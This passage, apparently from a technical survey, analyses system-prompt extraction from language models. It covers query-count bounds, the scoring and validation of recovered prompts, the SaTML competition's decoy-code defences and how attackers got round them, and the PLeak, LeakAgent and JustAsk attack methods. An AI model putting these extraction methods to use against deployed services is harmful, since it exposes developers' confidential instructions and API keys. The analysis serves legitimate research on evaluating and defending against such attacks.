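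With GPT-5.4 nano, the decoder did worse than a uniform guess on the entropy measure as well, scoring 10.65 to 11.52 bits against a baseline of 6.64. Scores can exceed the baseline because the measure penalises a decoder for giving the true digits a low probability. Similarly, a questioner who relies on wrong estimates of P(a | s, q) may become more confident in the wrong string with every answer.

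The method also requires the attacker to know the number's length. Fairoze and colleagues did not try to recover free-text secrets, because their method assumes a finite set of possible values. Their results show that a reply can leak several bits about a short number without stating it, but they give no estimate for the wording of a system prompt.

### The fewest questions that any method can use

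Capacity sets a minimum on the number of questions, whether or not the questioner adapts. Suppose the questioner asks N questions about a string drawn from K equally likely ones, then guesses the string with error probability at most ε.

1. The questioner starts with log₂ K bits of entropy.
2. Each answer removes at most C bits on average, so at least log₂ K − N × C bits remain after N questions.
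3. A questioner whose guess is usually right can't have much entropy left. Imagine describing the true string to someone who has heard the guess. Saying whether the guess is right takes h(ε) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens with probability ε, naming the right one out of the other K − 1 strings takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. The remaining entropy is therefore at most h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1). This is *Fano's inequality*.
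4. The amount in step 2 can't exceed the amount in step 3. Rearranging gives:

N ≥ (log₂ K − h(ε) − ε log₂(K − 1)) / C

If the strings are not equally likely, their entropy H(S) replaces the first log₂ K. With a 1% chance of failure, the minimum for the six-character code is 36 questions if the answers are always right, 127 if they are wrong 20% of the time and 1,215 if they are wrong 40% of the time. These minimums are close to the numbers in the table, which are for near-certainty.

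C has to be the maximum over every question the questioner could ask and every belief they could hold when asking it. The first guess at the start of the code gains only 0.12 bits. Using that figure as C would give a minimum of 35.7 ÷ 0.12, or about 300 questions, but the method takes 189 on average because later guesses gain more. The same kind of question gains a full bit once the questioner has narrowed a character down to two options. In a chat, the maximum also has to cover every possible conversation so far, since earlier messages can change the reply.

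The number of questions needed can be much higher than the minimum the formula gives. If the questioner accepts a 50% chance of failure and the answers are error-free, that minimum is 17. The questioner actually needs 35, because 34 yes-or-no answers can identify only about 30% of the codes.

The formula also helps explain why a string's length matters so little when the questioner asks for a recitation. If a request works one time in 25 and nothing else works better, C is 1.4 bits for the code and the minimum is 25 requests. For a string with a thousand times the entropy, C is also a thousand times larger, so the minimum is still about 25. To be 99% sure of at least one recitation, the questioner would need 113 requests in either case.

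The same inequality can be used to estimate how much a model leaked from a measured success rate. The adaptive method that Fairoze and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4.6 used one reply to a harmless request for each of the four digits, and it recovered the whole number 82% of the time. A random four-digit number has 13.3 bits of entropy, so the four replies together must have carried at least 10.2 bits for the method to succeed that often. That is an average of about 2.5 bits per reply, more than two perfect yes-or-no answers can carry.

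*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks* uses a simpler version of the bound: if each answer leaks at most b bits, an attacker needs at least H(S)/b questions to recover the whole secret. Its evidence comes from simulated attacks on a hypothetical corporate assistant, and its graph of leakage over time is labelled as illustrative. It reports that an attacker can recover an n-bit key with over 99% success by asking about n yes-or-no questions. For a 128-bit key, that would require fewer than one wrong answer in 12,000. If the model is almost perfectly reliable, the result follows because each answer halves the number of possible keys, but it provides little evidence that a deployed model would be that reliable.

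The same paper reports that, in one case, an attacker reconstructed a 500-word document with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits, far too few to reconstruct 500 words, so the replies must have contained long stretches of the document. This case is closer to recitation than to narrowing down the possible texts.

### A published bound that fails for short secrets

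Kaneko and Baldwin propose a different minimum. If each reply carries at most I bits about a target, they claim that every adaptive attacker who wants a failure rate of at most ε needs at least this many queries:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

This fails when the secret is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model always reports it correctly. The reply carries 1 bit, so one question is enough and the questioner is never wrong. But at ε = 0.01, the formula gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6, which means at least seven questions.

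The error is in the last steps of the proof. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, which for a one-bit secret becomes h(ε) ≥ H(T) − N × I, where H(T) is the entropy of the target. Kaneko and Baldwin then replace h(ε) with log₂(1/ε) and conclude that N × I must be at least log₂(1/ε). This conclusion omits H(T) and doesn't follow from the earlier inequality. Keeping H(T) gives N ≥ (1 − 0.08) / 1, or 0.92, which correctly allows a single question.

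The bound fails for noisy answers too. If answers about the bit are wrong 20% of the time, each carries 0.28 bits and the formula gives a minimum of 24 questions. But the majority of 13 independent answers is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Stopping as soon as one answer leads by four gives an even lower error rate and takes fewer than seven questions on average.

Kaneko and Baldwin argue that their bound is tight because a sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough, needs about the same number of queries. They treat I as equal to the average of two KL divergences, which measure how easily the replies distinguish a 0 from a 1. In the noisy example that average is 1.2 bits, more than four times the actual value of I. They are right that the number of questions grows with log(1/ε) when answers about a single bit are noisy, since each extra step in the lead divides the odds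 of an error by four, but the value of I does not determine how quickly it grows.

Their result for long strings is sounder. For K possible strings, they derive:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

This is a slightly weaker form of the Fano bound above. It assumes that, for any given string, the replies are independent and follow the same distribution. An attacker who rewrites the request after every reply breaks that assumption, but the bound still holds if we replace I with C, its maximum over queries and beliefs.

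The shorter formula, log₂(1/ε) / I, then follows if K is large enough. At ε = 0.01, K only has to be a little over 200 possible strings, so the formula is valid for the six-character code. But it is very weak because it leaves out the length of the string. With error-free yes-or-no answers, it gives a minimum of seven questions both for the code, where the longer formula gives 35, and for a system prompt with thousands of bits of entropy.

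### What the experiments measured

Kaneko and Baldwin also compared their formula with attacks on seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. They tested four levels of disclosure, in which the attacker saw the answer text alone, the text with the model's reasoning, the text with logits, or all three. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. For system prompts, an attack succeeded if the extracted text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches in the same order.

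The paper plots the number of queries against the estimated information per reply on logarithmic scales. If doubling the information halves the number of queries, the points fall on a line with a slope of −1. Adaptive attacks had slopes from −1.03 to −0.97 across the seven models. Fixed attacks, which tried paraphrases of the same request, had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. The paper states that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, although its table gives a p-value of 0.039 for one of the tests on DeepSeek-R1.

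Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the estimated information and increased the number of queries that attacks took, but the slope stayed close to −1.

The slopes are hard to interpret as evidence about recovering strings, because I in these experiments is information about a success flag, which records only whether the attack worked, and not about the hidden string. The flag has two values, so its entropy is at most 1 bit, however long the system prompt is. The adaptive attacks also did not try to narrow down a list of possible prompts. At most, the results show that attackers find a working request sooner when the replies reveal more about whether a request is working.

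Part of the pattern may also come from how the quantities are defined. An attack that rarely succeeds takes many queries, and a flag that is rarely positive has low entropy, so there is little information to find about it. Some inverse relationship would therefore appear even if the attacker learned nothing from the replies. The contrast with fixed attacks is also partly expected, because a fixed attacker ignores the logits. Revealing them can raise the estimated information but can't change the number of queries.

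The estimates of I add further uncertainty. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a language model to estimate the information in three ways and took the highest result. They call this conservative because each method aims to give a lower bound. But with limited data, each estimate can be too high by chance, and taking the highest makes an overestimate more likely.

MBZUAI, the university where both researchers work, reports in *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025) that the paper was a Spotlight at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. In the conference version, Kaneko and Baldwin state the assumption behind the long-string result more clearly but leave the faulty theorem unchanged, and there appears to be no published correction. The measured query counts, including the savings from logits and visible reasoning, do not depend on the theorem.

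## Deciding whether a recovered string is correct

In the competition, attackers could submit a code and find out whether it was right. Someone trying to recover a system prompt from a commercial service usually has no such check, and the model may present invented text as confidently as the real prompt. Researchers have to decide how closely a recovered text must match the hidden string to count as a success, and how to judge it when they don't have the hidden string.

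### Five ways to measure a match

When researchers know the hidden string, they can use several measures:

- *Exact match* requires the reply to be identical to the hidden string.
- *Substring match* requires the hidden string to appear, complete and unbroken, somewhere in the reply.
- *ROUGE-L* finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, ignoring any other words in between. Its recall version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the hidden string.
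- *Embedding similarity* uses a model to convert each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Texts with similar meanings score close to 1.
- *Near-verbatim recall* is the share of the hidden string that the reply reproduces in long, almost unbroken passages. Ahmed and colleagues use it for books.

These measures can disagree even on a very short text. The table scores five attempts to recover an invented 20-word system prompt: "You are a billing assistant for Larkfield Energy. Never offer refunds above 50 dollars. The staff override code is 7Q4XZ9." Near-verbatim recall suits much longer texts, so the last column uses a scaled-down version that counts runs of at least five words in the original order.

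| Recovered text | Exact match | Substring match | ROUGE-L recall | Runs of five or more words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt after "Here are my instructions:" | no | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The whole prompt with one character of the code wrong | no | no | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The whole prompt with "Always" instead of "Never" | no | no | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The three sentences in reverse order | no | no | 0.40 | 0.40 |
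| "I help Larkfield Energy customers with bills, and I can't refund more than 50 dollars." | no | no | 0.20 | 0 |

The text with a wrong code and the text with a reversed refund rule get the same high score. The text with every word right gets 0.40 because its sentences are out of order. The paraphrase scores lowest, although it reveals the refund limit. Embedding similarity would probably be high for all five because they share a subject, but the exact values depend on the embedding model.

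ROUGE-L recall is also less reliable for long replies, because they contain many common words and some will match the hidden string in the right order by chance. Near-verbatim recall avoids this by ignoring short matches, so Ahmed and colleagues regard it as a conservative basis for claiming that a model has reproduced its training text.

Researchers also use the same name for different measures. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) counts an exact match when every sentence of the prompt appears somewhere in the recovered text, so the version with an introduction and the version in reverse order would both pass. The paper also reports an approximate match, which requires a ROUGE-L recall of at least 0.9. The wrong code and the reversed rule would pass that test, but the version in reverse order would fail.

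The choice of measure can greatly change the results. On a set of 153 prompts that assign the model a role, Zhang and colleagues recovered 14.4% from Llama-2-chat-7B by their exact measure and 76.5% by their approximate one. Das and colleagues, who allow no extra text in an exact match, report an average exact-match score of 0.004 for the same attack on a Llama model. The models and prompts differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the stricter definition, since a single introductory line rules out a match. For their headline success rate, Das and colleagues instead require an embedding similarity of at least 0.9. With three smaller models, they found fewer exact and substring matches on longer prompts, while embedding similarity and ROUGE-L stayed high.

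### Matching the measure to the secret

The right measure depends on what someone could do with the recovered text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and judged that more than 80% on each platform leaked their system prompts. All the leaked prompts contained task instructions and operating rules, which an attacker could use to copy the application. About 1.6% contained access secrets such as API keys, which programs use as passwords to call other services. The prompt of one popular travel-planning application included the developer's key for a mapping service.

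A recovered key has to match exactly, because one wrong character makes it useless. Embedding similarity can count a wrong key as a leak. An operating rule can leak in a paraphrase that shares hardly any words with the original, and exact match would miss it. ROUGE-L is a reasonable compromise for comparing the wording of a whole prompt, but someone still has to read the differences. With a memorised book, the concern is usually copied expression, so long near-verbatim passages matter more than an accurate plot summary.

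### Agreement between attempts

All of these measures need the hidden string. Without it, researchers often ask several times, in several ways, and compare the replies. Zhang and colleagues give the reasoning in an early form: if different requests produce consistent texts, the model is less likely to have invented them. The argument relies on four premises:

1. A model that recites its system prompt gives much the same text each time, because the text in its context hasn't changed.
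2. A model that invents a prompt gives different texts on different attempts.
3. The comparison picks up the details in which a genuine prompt would differ from an invented one.
4. Genuine texts are not too rare to begin with.

A recovered text can agree with a second attempt and still be invented. Suppose that 30% of recovered texts are genuine, that a genuine text agrees with a second attempt 95% of the time, and that an invented one agrees 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 texts, 300 are genuine and 285 of those agree. Of the 700 invented texts, 140 agree. A text that agrees is therefore genuine with probability 285 ÷ 425, or 0.67, so about a third of the apparent successes are false. Disagreement is more informative here, because only 15 of the 575 texts that disagree are genuine.

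The result depends heavily on how often invented texts agree. If they agreed only 2% of the time, a text that passed the test would be genuine with probability 0.95. If they agreed 60% of the time, the probability would be 0.40. At 95%, the test would be worthless because the probability would stay at 0.30.

As with repeated yes-or-no questions, a third matching attempt helps only if the errors are independent. It then raises the probability that the string is correct from 0.67 to 0.91. The probability stays at 0.67 if the model always invents the same string.

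A model that invents a prompt is likely to invent a similar one on each attempt, because every attempt uses the same weights. Its training data probably includes many descriptions of AI assistants, and sometimes the output of other assistants. When asked for its instructions, a model with none in its context can still draw on this material, and will tend to describe a helpful, honest assistant that declines harmful requests. Rewording the request won't necessarily change that description. Comparing different models doesn't solve the problem, because their training data overlaps.

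Zhang and colleagues tested agreement between recovered texts using prompts they already knew. They trained a small model on 16,000 recovered texts to estimate how much of the prompt each one contained, given the other texts recovered from the same prompt. Predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct more than 90% of the time for most of the language models tested, and 80% of the time for Alpaca-7B. These results are good partly because most of the attack's final guesses were genuine. In the hypothetical example, raising the share of genuine texts from 30% to 90% raises the probability that a text that passes the test is genuine from 0.67 to 0.98, even though the test is no better.

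Yang and colleagues asked developers to confirm the recovered text where they could find contact details. For many of their 1,200 applications they could not, so they relied on agreement between replies. They sent the same request ten times and counted a leak if at least seven replies had consistent content and two researchers, working separately, accepted it. Reviewers can reject obviously generic text, but because both read the same replies, both could accept detailed text that the model invented and repeated consistently.

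### What JustAsk's consistency score shows

Zheng and colleagues test whether JustAsk, their agent that learns which types of request work, has succeeded by checking how well the texts it recovers agree. They measure the embedding similarity between texts recovered with the same type of request and between texts recovered with different types, then average the two. They count a score of 0.7 or more as a success. JustAsk reached that score on all 41 commercial models, so the paper claims 100% success. The success rate would have been 73.2% with a threshold of 0.8 and 46.3% with a threshold of 0.85.

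Most of the recovered texts are ones that a model could invent consistently. Zheng and colleagues classed 68% as weak, containing little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest. Another 29% had detailed rules, and only Grok's contained verbatim prompt text. In the paper's worked example, two texts from an unnamed model score 0.891. Both describe an assistant that values helpfulness, safety and honesty and declines harmful requests, which would fit almost any commercial model.

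It is also unclear whether every model had a system prompt to recover. Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and 29 of them were open-weight models or modified versions of other models. Developers who use such models this way normally supply their own system prompt. Without one, there may be nothing hidden in the context, but the model can still describe its supposed instructions. A control would be to put the same questions to a model known to have no system prompt and measure how consistent its replies are. If it also scored above 0.7, passing that threshold would be very weak evidence that a recovered prompt was real.

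Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) produced text naming the wrong company as their developer. All eleven passed the consistency test, but the recovered texts are almost certainly wrong on this point, because a real system prompt is unlikely to name the wrong developer. Step3, a StepFun model, scored 0.77 even though its output named three different developers depending on the type of request. Six models never produced the right developer's name for any request. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training on the output of better-known models, which would also explain why some were so persistent.

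These mistakes show that agreement does not rule out a basic factual error. The rest of those eleven texts could still be genuine, and the other 30 could be wrong elsewhere despite naming the right company. Outsiders can check the developer's name, but not most of the other claims in a recovered prompt.

Zheng and colleagues compared some of their recovered texts with real prompts. The closest match was for Explore, a helper agent in Claude Code that can read files but not change them. The recovered text had a similarity of 0.94 to a copy that other people had obtained by decompiling the software. Both texts contained the same read-only restrictions, which a model would be unlikely to invent from a general idea of an assistant. This is good evidence that JustAsk recovered the content of that prompt, although the wording differed, so it did not recover the exact string. Success with a detailed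 prompt in one product also doesn't validate generic texts from 41 other models.

Other comparisons were more mixed, with a similarity of 0.89 for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose prompt xAI had published, and 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI, two coding tools with public source code. Zheng and colleagues also argue that the recovered prompts have the structure described in earlier research, and report that 91% contain explicit priorities between instructions. But a model could have learned that structure from the same research. The paper's full table also marks such priorities for only 12 of the 41 models.

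Zheng and colleagues' strongest statistical claim is that, in tests with known prompts, the consistency score had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. But they built the prompts for their controlled tests of defences from texts that JustAsk had recovered earlier, and their template consists mainly of the usual principles and refusals. If a model ignored its prompt and described a typical assistant, its answer would still resemble such a prompt. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures agreement, not accuracy, when the true prompt is unavailable.

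### Planted strings and control texts

A random string avoids most of these problems because a model can't produce it from training. If a tester puts a new six-character code in a system prompt and the attack recovers it, the probability that the model produced the same code by chance is about one in 57 billion. The SaTML competition and the experiments by Fairoze and colleagues both relied on random strings. Testers can only plant a string in a system they control, so this test can show that a method recovers text from the context, but not that a prompt recovered from someone else's service is genuine.

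Zheng and colleagues originally planted API keys and other secrets in their test prompts, but dropped them because the secrets "proved impractical to extract" and, they say, rarely appear in real system prompts. They measured similarity instead, which may be reasonable for a study of leaked rules. Their controlled tests therefore show how well JustAsk recovers the gist of a prompt. The difficulty of extracting the planted secrets suggests that it is much worse at recovering exact strings. Testers who want to know how much of a prompt an attack recovers could plant a random but harmless phrase in each section.

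Tests of memorisation need control texts, which are comparable passages that the model never saw in training. If the method produces those too, a match doesn't prove memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes two such controls. One applies the method to Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The other tests Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training data for Llama 3.1 ended in July 2024. For one of the four, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the method recovered only the copyright notice, however much of the preceding text the researchers supplied.

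The copyright notice is an exception because publishers print almost the same notice in thousands of books, so a model can reproduce it without having seen this particular book. Lists, legal phrases and famous quotations could also cause false matches, so researchers need to exclude them or require a match long enough to rule them out.

### Published prompts and matching behaviour

Some developers publish their system prompts, which allows a direct comparison, but the published version may not be the one in use. Zhang and colleagues recovered a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet on 13 March 2024 and compared it with a version dated 4 March that an Anthropic employee had posted. The two were very similar, but the recovered text had one extra sentence and lacked three that were in the posted version. Requests in several languages produced the same differences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Anthropic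 had updated the prompt in the meantime. An update is plausible, particularly for the extra sentence, but the results would have been equally consistent if the model had always left out the same three sentences.

A questioner can also test a recovered prompt by giving it to the same underlying model, asking that model and the service the same questions, and checking whether the replies are alike. Zhang and colleagues used a comparison like this to identify the model behind a service. They set up 60 test services using six models, gave each of the six the recovered prompt, and chose the one whose replies shared the most wording with the service's. This identified the correct model 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

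Matching behaviour is good evidence for the rules in a prompt but weaker evidence for its wording, because many different prompts produce similar replies. It also provides no evidence about a rule that none of the questions test. Testing the refund limit in the billing example would require asking for a refund of more than 50 dollars. The override code might not affect ordinary replies.

### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

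Because of random sampling, two sets of replies will differ somewhat even when they come from the same model with the same prompt. Deciding whether the difference is larger than chance would produce is a statistical problem. Levin and colleagues (2025) designed a method called Prompt Detective for developers who suspect that someone else is using their system prompt, a task they call *prompt membership inference*. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe how it works:

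1. Choose a set of questions and collect k replies to each, both from the service and from a reference model running the known prompt.
2. Convert every reply into an embedding, average the embeddings for each side, and calculate the similarity of the two averages.
3. For each question, mix the 2k embeddings together, split them at random into two groups of k, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
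4. Count how often the random splits produce a similarity as low as the real one. This proportion is the p-value.

If the two prompts are the same, it doesn't matter which prompt a reply came from, so the real similarity should look like those from the random splits. Suppose only 12 of 1,000 random splits have a similarity as low as the real one. The p-value is then 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result is that the prompts are different. If 400 splits have a similarity that low, the p-value is 0.4 and the result is "insufficient evidence".

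That second result doesn't mean the prompts are the same. The questions may not cover anything on which the prompts differ, or there may be too few replies to reveal the difference. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), which uses a related test, notes that its test can detect only differences that affect the similarity scores.

Kröger and Barkett adapted Prompt Detective to check whether a provider had changed a system prompt to favour a religious or political viewpoint. Across all their experiments, the adapted test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised a false alarm in 5 of 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. It also detected the change in all 37 tests on the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4, although those tests all used the same edit. The questions were about religion, politics or general worldview, where these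 changes were likely to show, so the test might do worse with unrelated questions.

The test may also be too sensitive for checking a recovered prompt. Levin and colleagues found that even typos in a system prompt could cause a detectable difference, so a recovered prompt that gets every rule right but a few words wrong might fail.

A different model could also cause a failure. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) lists several reasons why a service's replies might not match a reference model's: an injected prompt, further training, a replacement model, or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). Providers may have legitimate reasons for some of these differences, so *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for model substitution that allows for the different ways honest providers serve the same model. The test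 stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services checked, but it does not test the prompt.

A prompt test is more informative if the questioner also runs it on prompts that should fail. They could use the same questions to compare the service with the same model under the recovered prompt, a generic prompt and no prompt. If the test rejects only the last two, the questions were able to reveal a difference and the recovered text is the best match of the three. If it rejects none of them, it provides no evidence that the recovered text is genuine.

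## Recovering system prompts by adapting the request

All of these checks start from a recovered text, and the usual way to get one is to make the model recite its system prompt. Das and colleagues write the attacker's goal as P(R = S | AQ) = 1, where S is the system prompt, AQ is the attacker's message and R is the reply. The ideal message always makes the model output the exact system prompt and nothing else. Searching for such a message usually takes much less effort than narrowing down the possible texts.

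### What one recitation is worth

In some of their tests, Zheng and colleagues used a known system prompt of 1,168 tokens. Its entropy depends on how well the questioner could predict the text. If we roughly assume that each token adds 3 bits given the text before it, the whole prompt has about 3,500 bits.

Narrowing down the prompt with yes-or-no questions would take at least 3,500 of them if every answer were correct, and about 12,600 if one answer in five were wrong. A request for the whole prompt that works one time in 25 gains an average of 140 bits per attempt, while a yes-or-no question gains at most 1 bit. The request gains more on average than a perfect yes-or-no question if it works more than once in 3,500 attempts, or more than once in 1,168 if each token adds only 1 bit.

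This calculation treats attempts as independent, but a model that refuses a request once may well refuse the same wording again. The questioner therefore has to try different requests. If only one of 28 requests works, trying them in random order without repeats takes 14.5 attempts on average and 28 at most, however long the system prompt is.

Narrowing doesn't avoid this search either, because a model may refuse yes-or-no questions about its instructions. Narrowing makes more sense when the secret is short, or when the model will discuss the text but never repeat it.

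### Hand-written requests

Debenedetti and colleagues credit Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro with introducing prompt leaking as a type of attack in 2022, although Riley Goodside had already pointed it out on social media. Perez and Ribeiro wrote their requests by hand and tried them on GPT-3.

Zhang and colleagues tested this systematically. They wrote five requests, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, and sent each request to every target in a new conversation. A trained model then picked the reply most likely to be genuine. The attack needed only the text of the replies. On GPT-4, the researchers used just the 15 most effective requests, and recovering each prompt cost less than a dollar.

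Across three sets of prompts, this fixed list recovered 68% to 95% of prompts by the approximate measure, depending on the model. The original five requests were enough for most prompts in the development set. Some of the 11 models mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but they leaked their prompts too. It was slightly easier to extract prompts from more capable models (a correlation of 0.28), but with so few models this could easily be chance.

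### The 2024 SaTML competition

In the SaTML competition, teams designed defences that other people then tried to break. Each defence protected a six-character code in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. Teams could add up to 512 characters of instructions, a short program to filter replies, and a second filter that used a language model. The organisers rejected defences that made the chatbot much less useful, and accepted 44 of the 72 submitted. Of the 65 teams that attacked them, 35 extracted at least one code.

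The scoring discouraged long searches. A team that recovered a code in one scored chat earned 1,000 points before bonuses and adjustments. Each further chat reduced this by 50 points, so the base score reached zero at 21 chats. Practice chats did not reduce the score, so teams had reason to work out a request in practice and use it once in the scored round.

Teams seem to have mostly varied a few templates. The 137,063 chats had 40,878 different first messages, but only 6,402 different openings, judged by the first 20 characters.

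Longer conversations succeeded more often. By our calculation from the published breakdown, 3.3% of chats with a single attacker message succeeded, compared with 9.7% of those with four or more. Some of this difference may come from who wrote the longer chats and when attackers gave up. If teams abandoned chats after a flat refusal and continued those that looked promising, the length of a chat would partly be a result of the model's replies.

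All three winning defences put fake codes in the system prompt. One of the winning attack teams kept getting the same wrong codes however it worded the request, and concluded that they were decoys. A consistency test like those in the previous section would have accepted the decoys, because they were in the context and the model recited them reliably. The team recovered the real code by identifying the decoys one at a time and excluding them from later requests.

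Filters also gave attackers information. Some defences returned a different reply when the output contained the true code, so a team could check a candidate without using one of its ten guesses. Other filters replaced characters from the code wherever they appeared, so attackers could work out those characters from the changes in ordinary answers. Both methods are forms of narrowing, and they worked because the defence itself responded reliably.

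Models that followed instructions better were not clearly safer. A defending team observed that GPT-3.5 followed its protective instructions more closely than Llama-2 did, but was also better at following an attacker's instructions to disguise the code once the attacker had got it to comply. Six of the seven best defences used Llama-2.

### Learning from prompts the attacker already knows

Writing requests by hand is slow, so later researchers automated it. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, optimise a request on a substitute model whose weights they control, then send it to a target they can only query. They score a request q by how likely it makes the substitute to recite the first t tokens of a known prompt s:

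L(q, t) = −Σ (1/t) log P(s₁, …, s_t | s, q)

The sum is over a set of known prompts, and a lower value means that recitation is more likely. The search goes like this:

1. Put each known prompt in the substitute model's context. The default for role-playing prompts is a set of 16.
2. Start with a request made of random tokens, 12 by default for these prompts.
3. Use the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change would affect L, to shortlist replacements for each token. Test the shortlist and keep the single best replacement. Repeat until nothing improves.
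4. Do this first for the opening 30 tokens of the known prompts, then for 60, and so on up to their full length.
5. Send several finished requests to the target, compare the replies in pairs and keep the longest text that two of them share.

Starting with the opening tokens makes the problem easier because once a model has begun to recite a prompt, it is likely to continue with the prompt's next token.

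Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on 50 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots. They chose applications with public system prompts so that they could check the results. These prompts were short, averaging 97 tokens. Four PLeak requests recovered 68% of them exactly, and one request recovered 42%. The requests from Zhang and colleagues recovered 20%, and those from Perez and Ribeiro recovered 2%.

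The optimisation may explain less of this advantage than it seems. PLeak also had the model return the prompt in a slightly altered form that a filter would be less likely to recognise. Hui and colleagues say this raised the substring-match rate by around 0.50. The full attack scored 0.72 on that measure, so without the alteration it might have scored about 0.22, slightly below the 0.24 for Zhang and colleagues' hand-written requests.

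PLeak adapts its requests to the substitute model and fixes them before sending any to the target, so it is non-adaptive in the sense used here. This reduces the number of queries to the target but relies on the two models behaving alike.

In *LeakAgent*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) got much worse results from PLeak on newer models, with average similarity scores below 0.14. Their own method uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and does not need gradients from a substitute model. The attacking model writes a request, the target replies, and a program scores how closely the reply matches the known system prompt. Training makes the attacking model more likely to write requests like those that scored well.

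Nie and colleagues give partial credit for inexact recitations, because otherwise almost every early attempt would score zero and the attacker would have nothing to learn from. The number of word changes separating the recitation from the system prompt determines 90% of the score, and how close they are in length determines the rest. They also make the first few tokens of each request more random and reward successful requests that differ from earlier ones, so that the attacker doesn't settle too soon on one approach.

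LeakAgent was trained on 88 system prompts and tested on 58 others. Against GPT-4o, its average similarity was 0.75, compared with 0.47 for hand-written requests and 0.66 for PromptFuzz, which makes random changes to requests and keeps the ones that work. By the same measure, LeakAgent had almost no advantage over PromptFuzz on Claude 3 Haiku and did slightly worse than PromptFuzz on Llama 3.1 70B.

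These scores are higher than a real attacker could expect. For each test prompt, the researchers sent five requests ten times each and scored only the reply closest to the true prompt. An attacker who doesn't know the prompt can't pick out that reply as reliably.

Nie and colleagues also tested LeakAgent and the hand-written requests on 12 applications from OpenAI's GPT Store. LeakAgent succeeded on all 12 and the hand-written requests on nine, but success meant only that outside reviewers thought the recovered text was related to the application. The attacking model was no longer learning by then, so it could not use what these applications revealed to improve its requests.

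### JustAsk as a bandit problem

JustAsk learns while it questions the target. Zheng and colleagues treat the choice of request as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Playing the best machine so far earns money now, but trying the others may reveal a better one.

In JustAsk, each machine is one of the 28 types of request, or strategies. Half of them use a single message and half use a sequence of messages. JustAsk chooses the strategy with the highest upper confidence bound:

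UCB(s) = r̄_s + c√(ln N / n_s)

Here s is a strategy, r̄_s is the share of its attempts that have succeeded, n_s is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. This bonus shrinks each time the agent tries that strategy and grows slowly while it tries others. The constant c, which Zheng and colleagues set to √2, controls the size of the bonus. They allow 20 attempts per model.

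Suppose there are only three strategies and the agent has made ten attempts:

| Strategy | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| C | 0 of 2 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The agent tries B next, even though A's success rate is almost twice as high, because B's three attempts are weaker evidence than A's five. If B fails, its score drops to 1.34 and the agent tries A next, which scores 1.58. If B succeeds, its score rises to 1.59 and the agent tries B again.

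After choosing a strategy, a language model writes the messages and can react to replies within a conversation. The agent then checks whether the recovered texts are consistent and records a success or failure. Zheng and colleagues call the system "self-evolving", but it adapts only its choice among fixed strategies.

The published procedure stops at the first success, so while the search is running, every strategy the agent has tried on that model has a success rate of zero. The formula therefore picks the strategy with the fewest attempts. An untried strategy has an unlimited bonus because n_s is zero. The usual convention is to try every option once before repeating any, so with 28 strategies and 20 attempts, the agent would never repeat one.

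If followed literally, then, the procedure tries the strategies on a list one by one until one works, and it could never produce the table above. The success rates could matter if the agent carried them over from other models or kept searching after a success, but Zheng and colleagues describe the learning as specific to each target. The language model also reasons about which strategy suits the target, which may explain more of the adaptation than the formula does. For example, all the first attempts used single-message strategies, although nothing in the formula favours them.

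This formula was also designed for a different goal, maximising a gambler's total payout over many plays. Someone trying to recover a system prompt needs the model to recite it in full only once, and gains little from repeating a successful request except to check the result.

### What JustAsk recovered

Zheng and colleagues claim that JustAsk succeeded on all 41 commercial models, but this result depends on their lenient consistency threshold. In their lay summary for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the work, they say only that JustAsk recovered the instructions "nearly every time".

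| Type of model | Models | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, available only through a provider | 12 | 4.8 |
| Open weights | 23 | 2.4 |
| Community fine-tunes (open models that users have trained further) | 6 | 1.3 |

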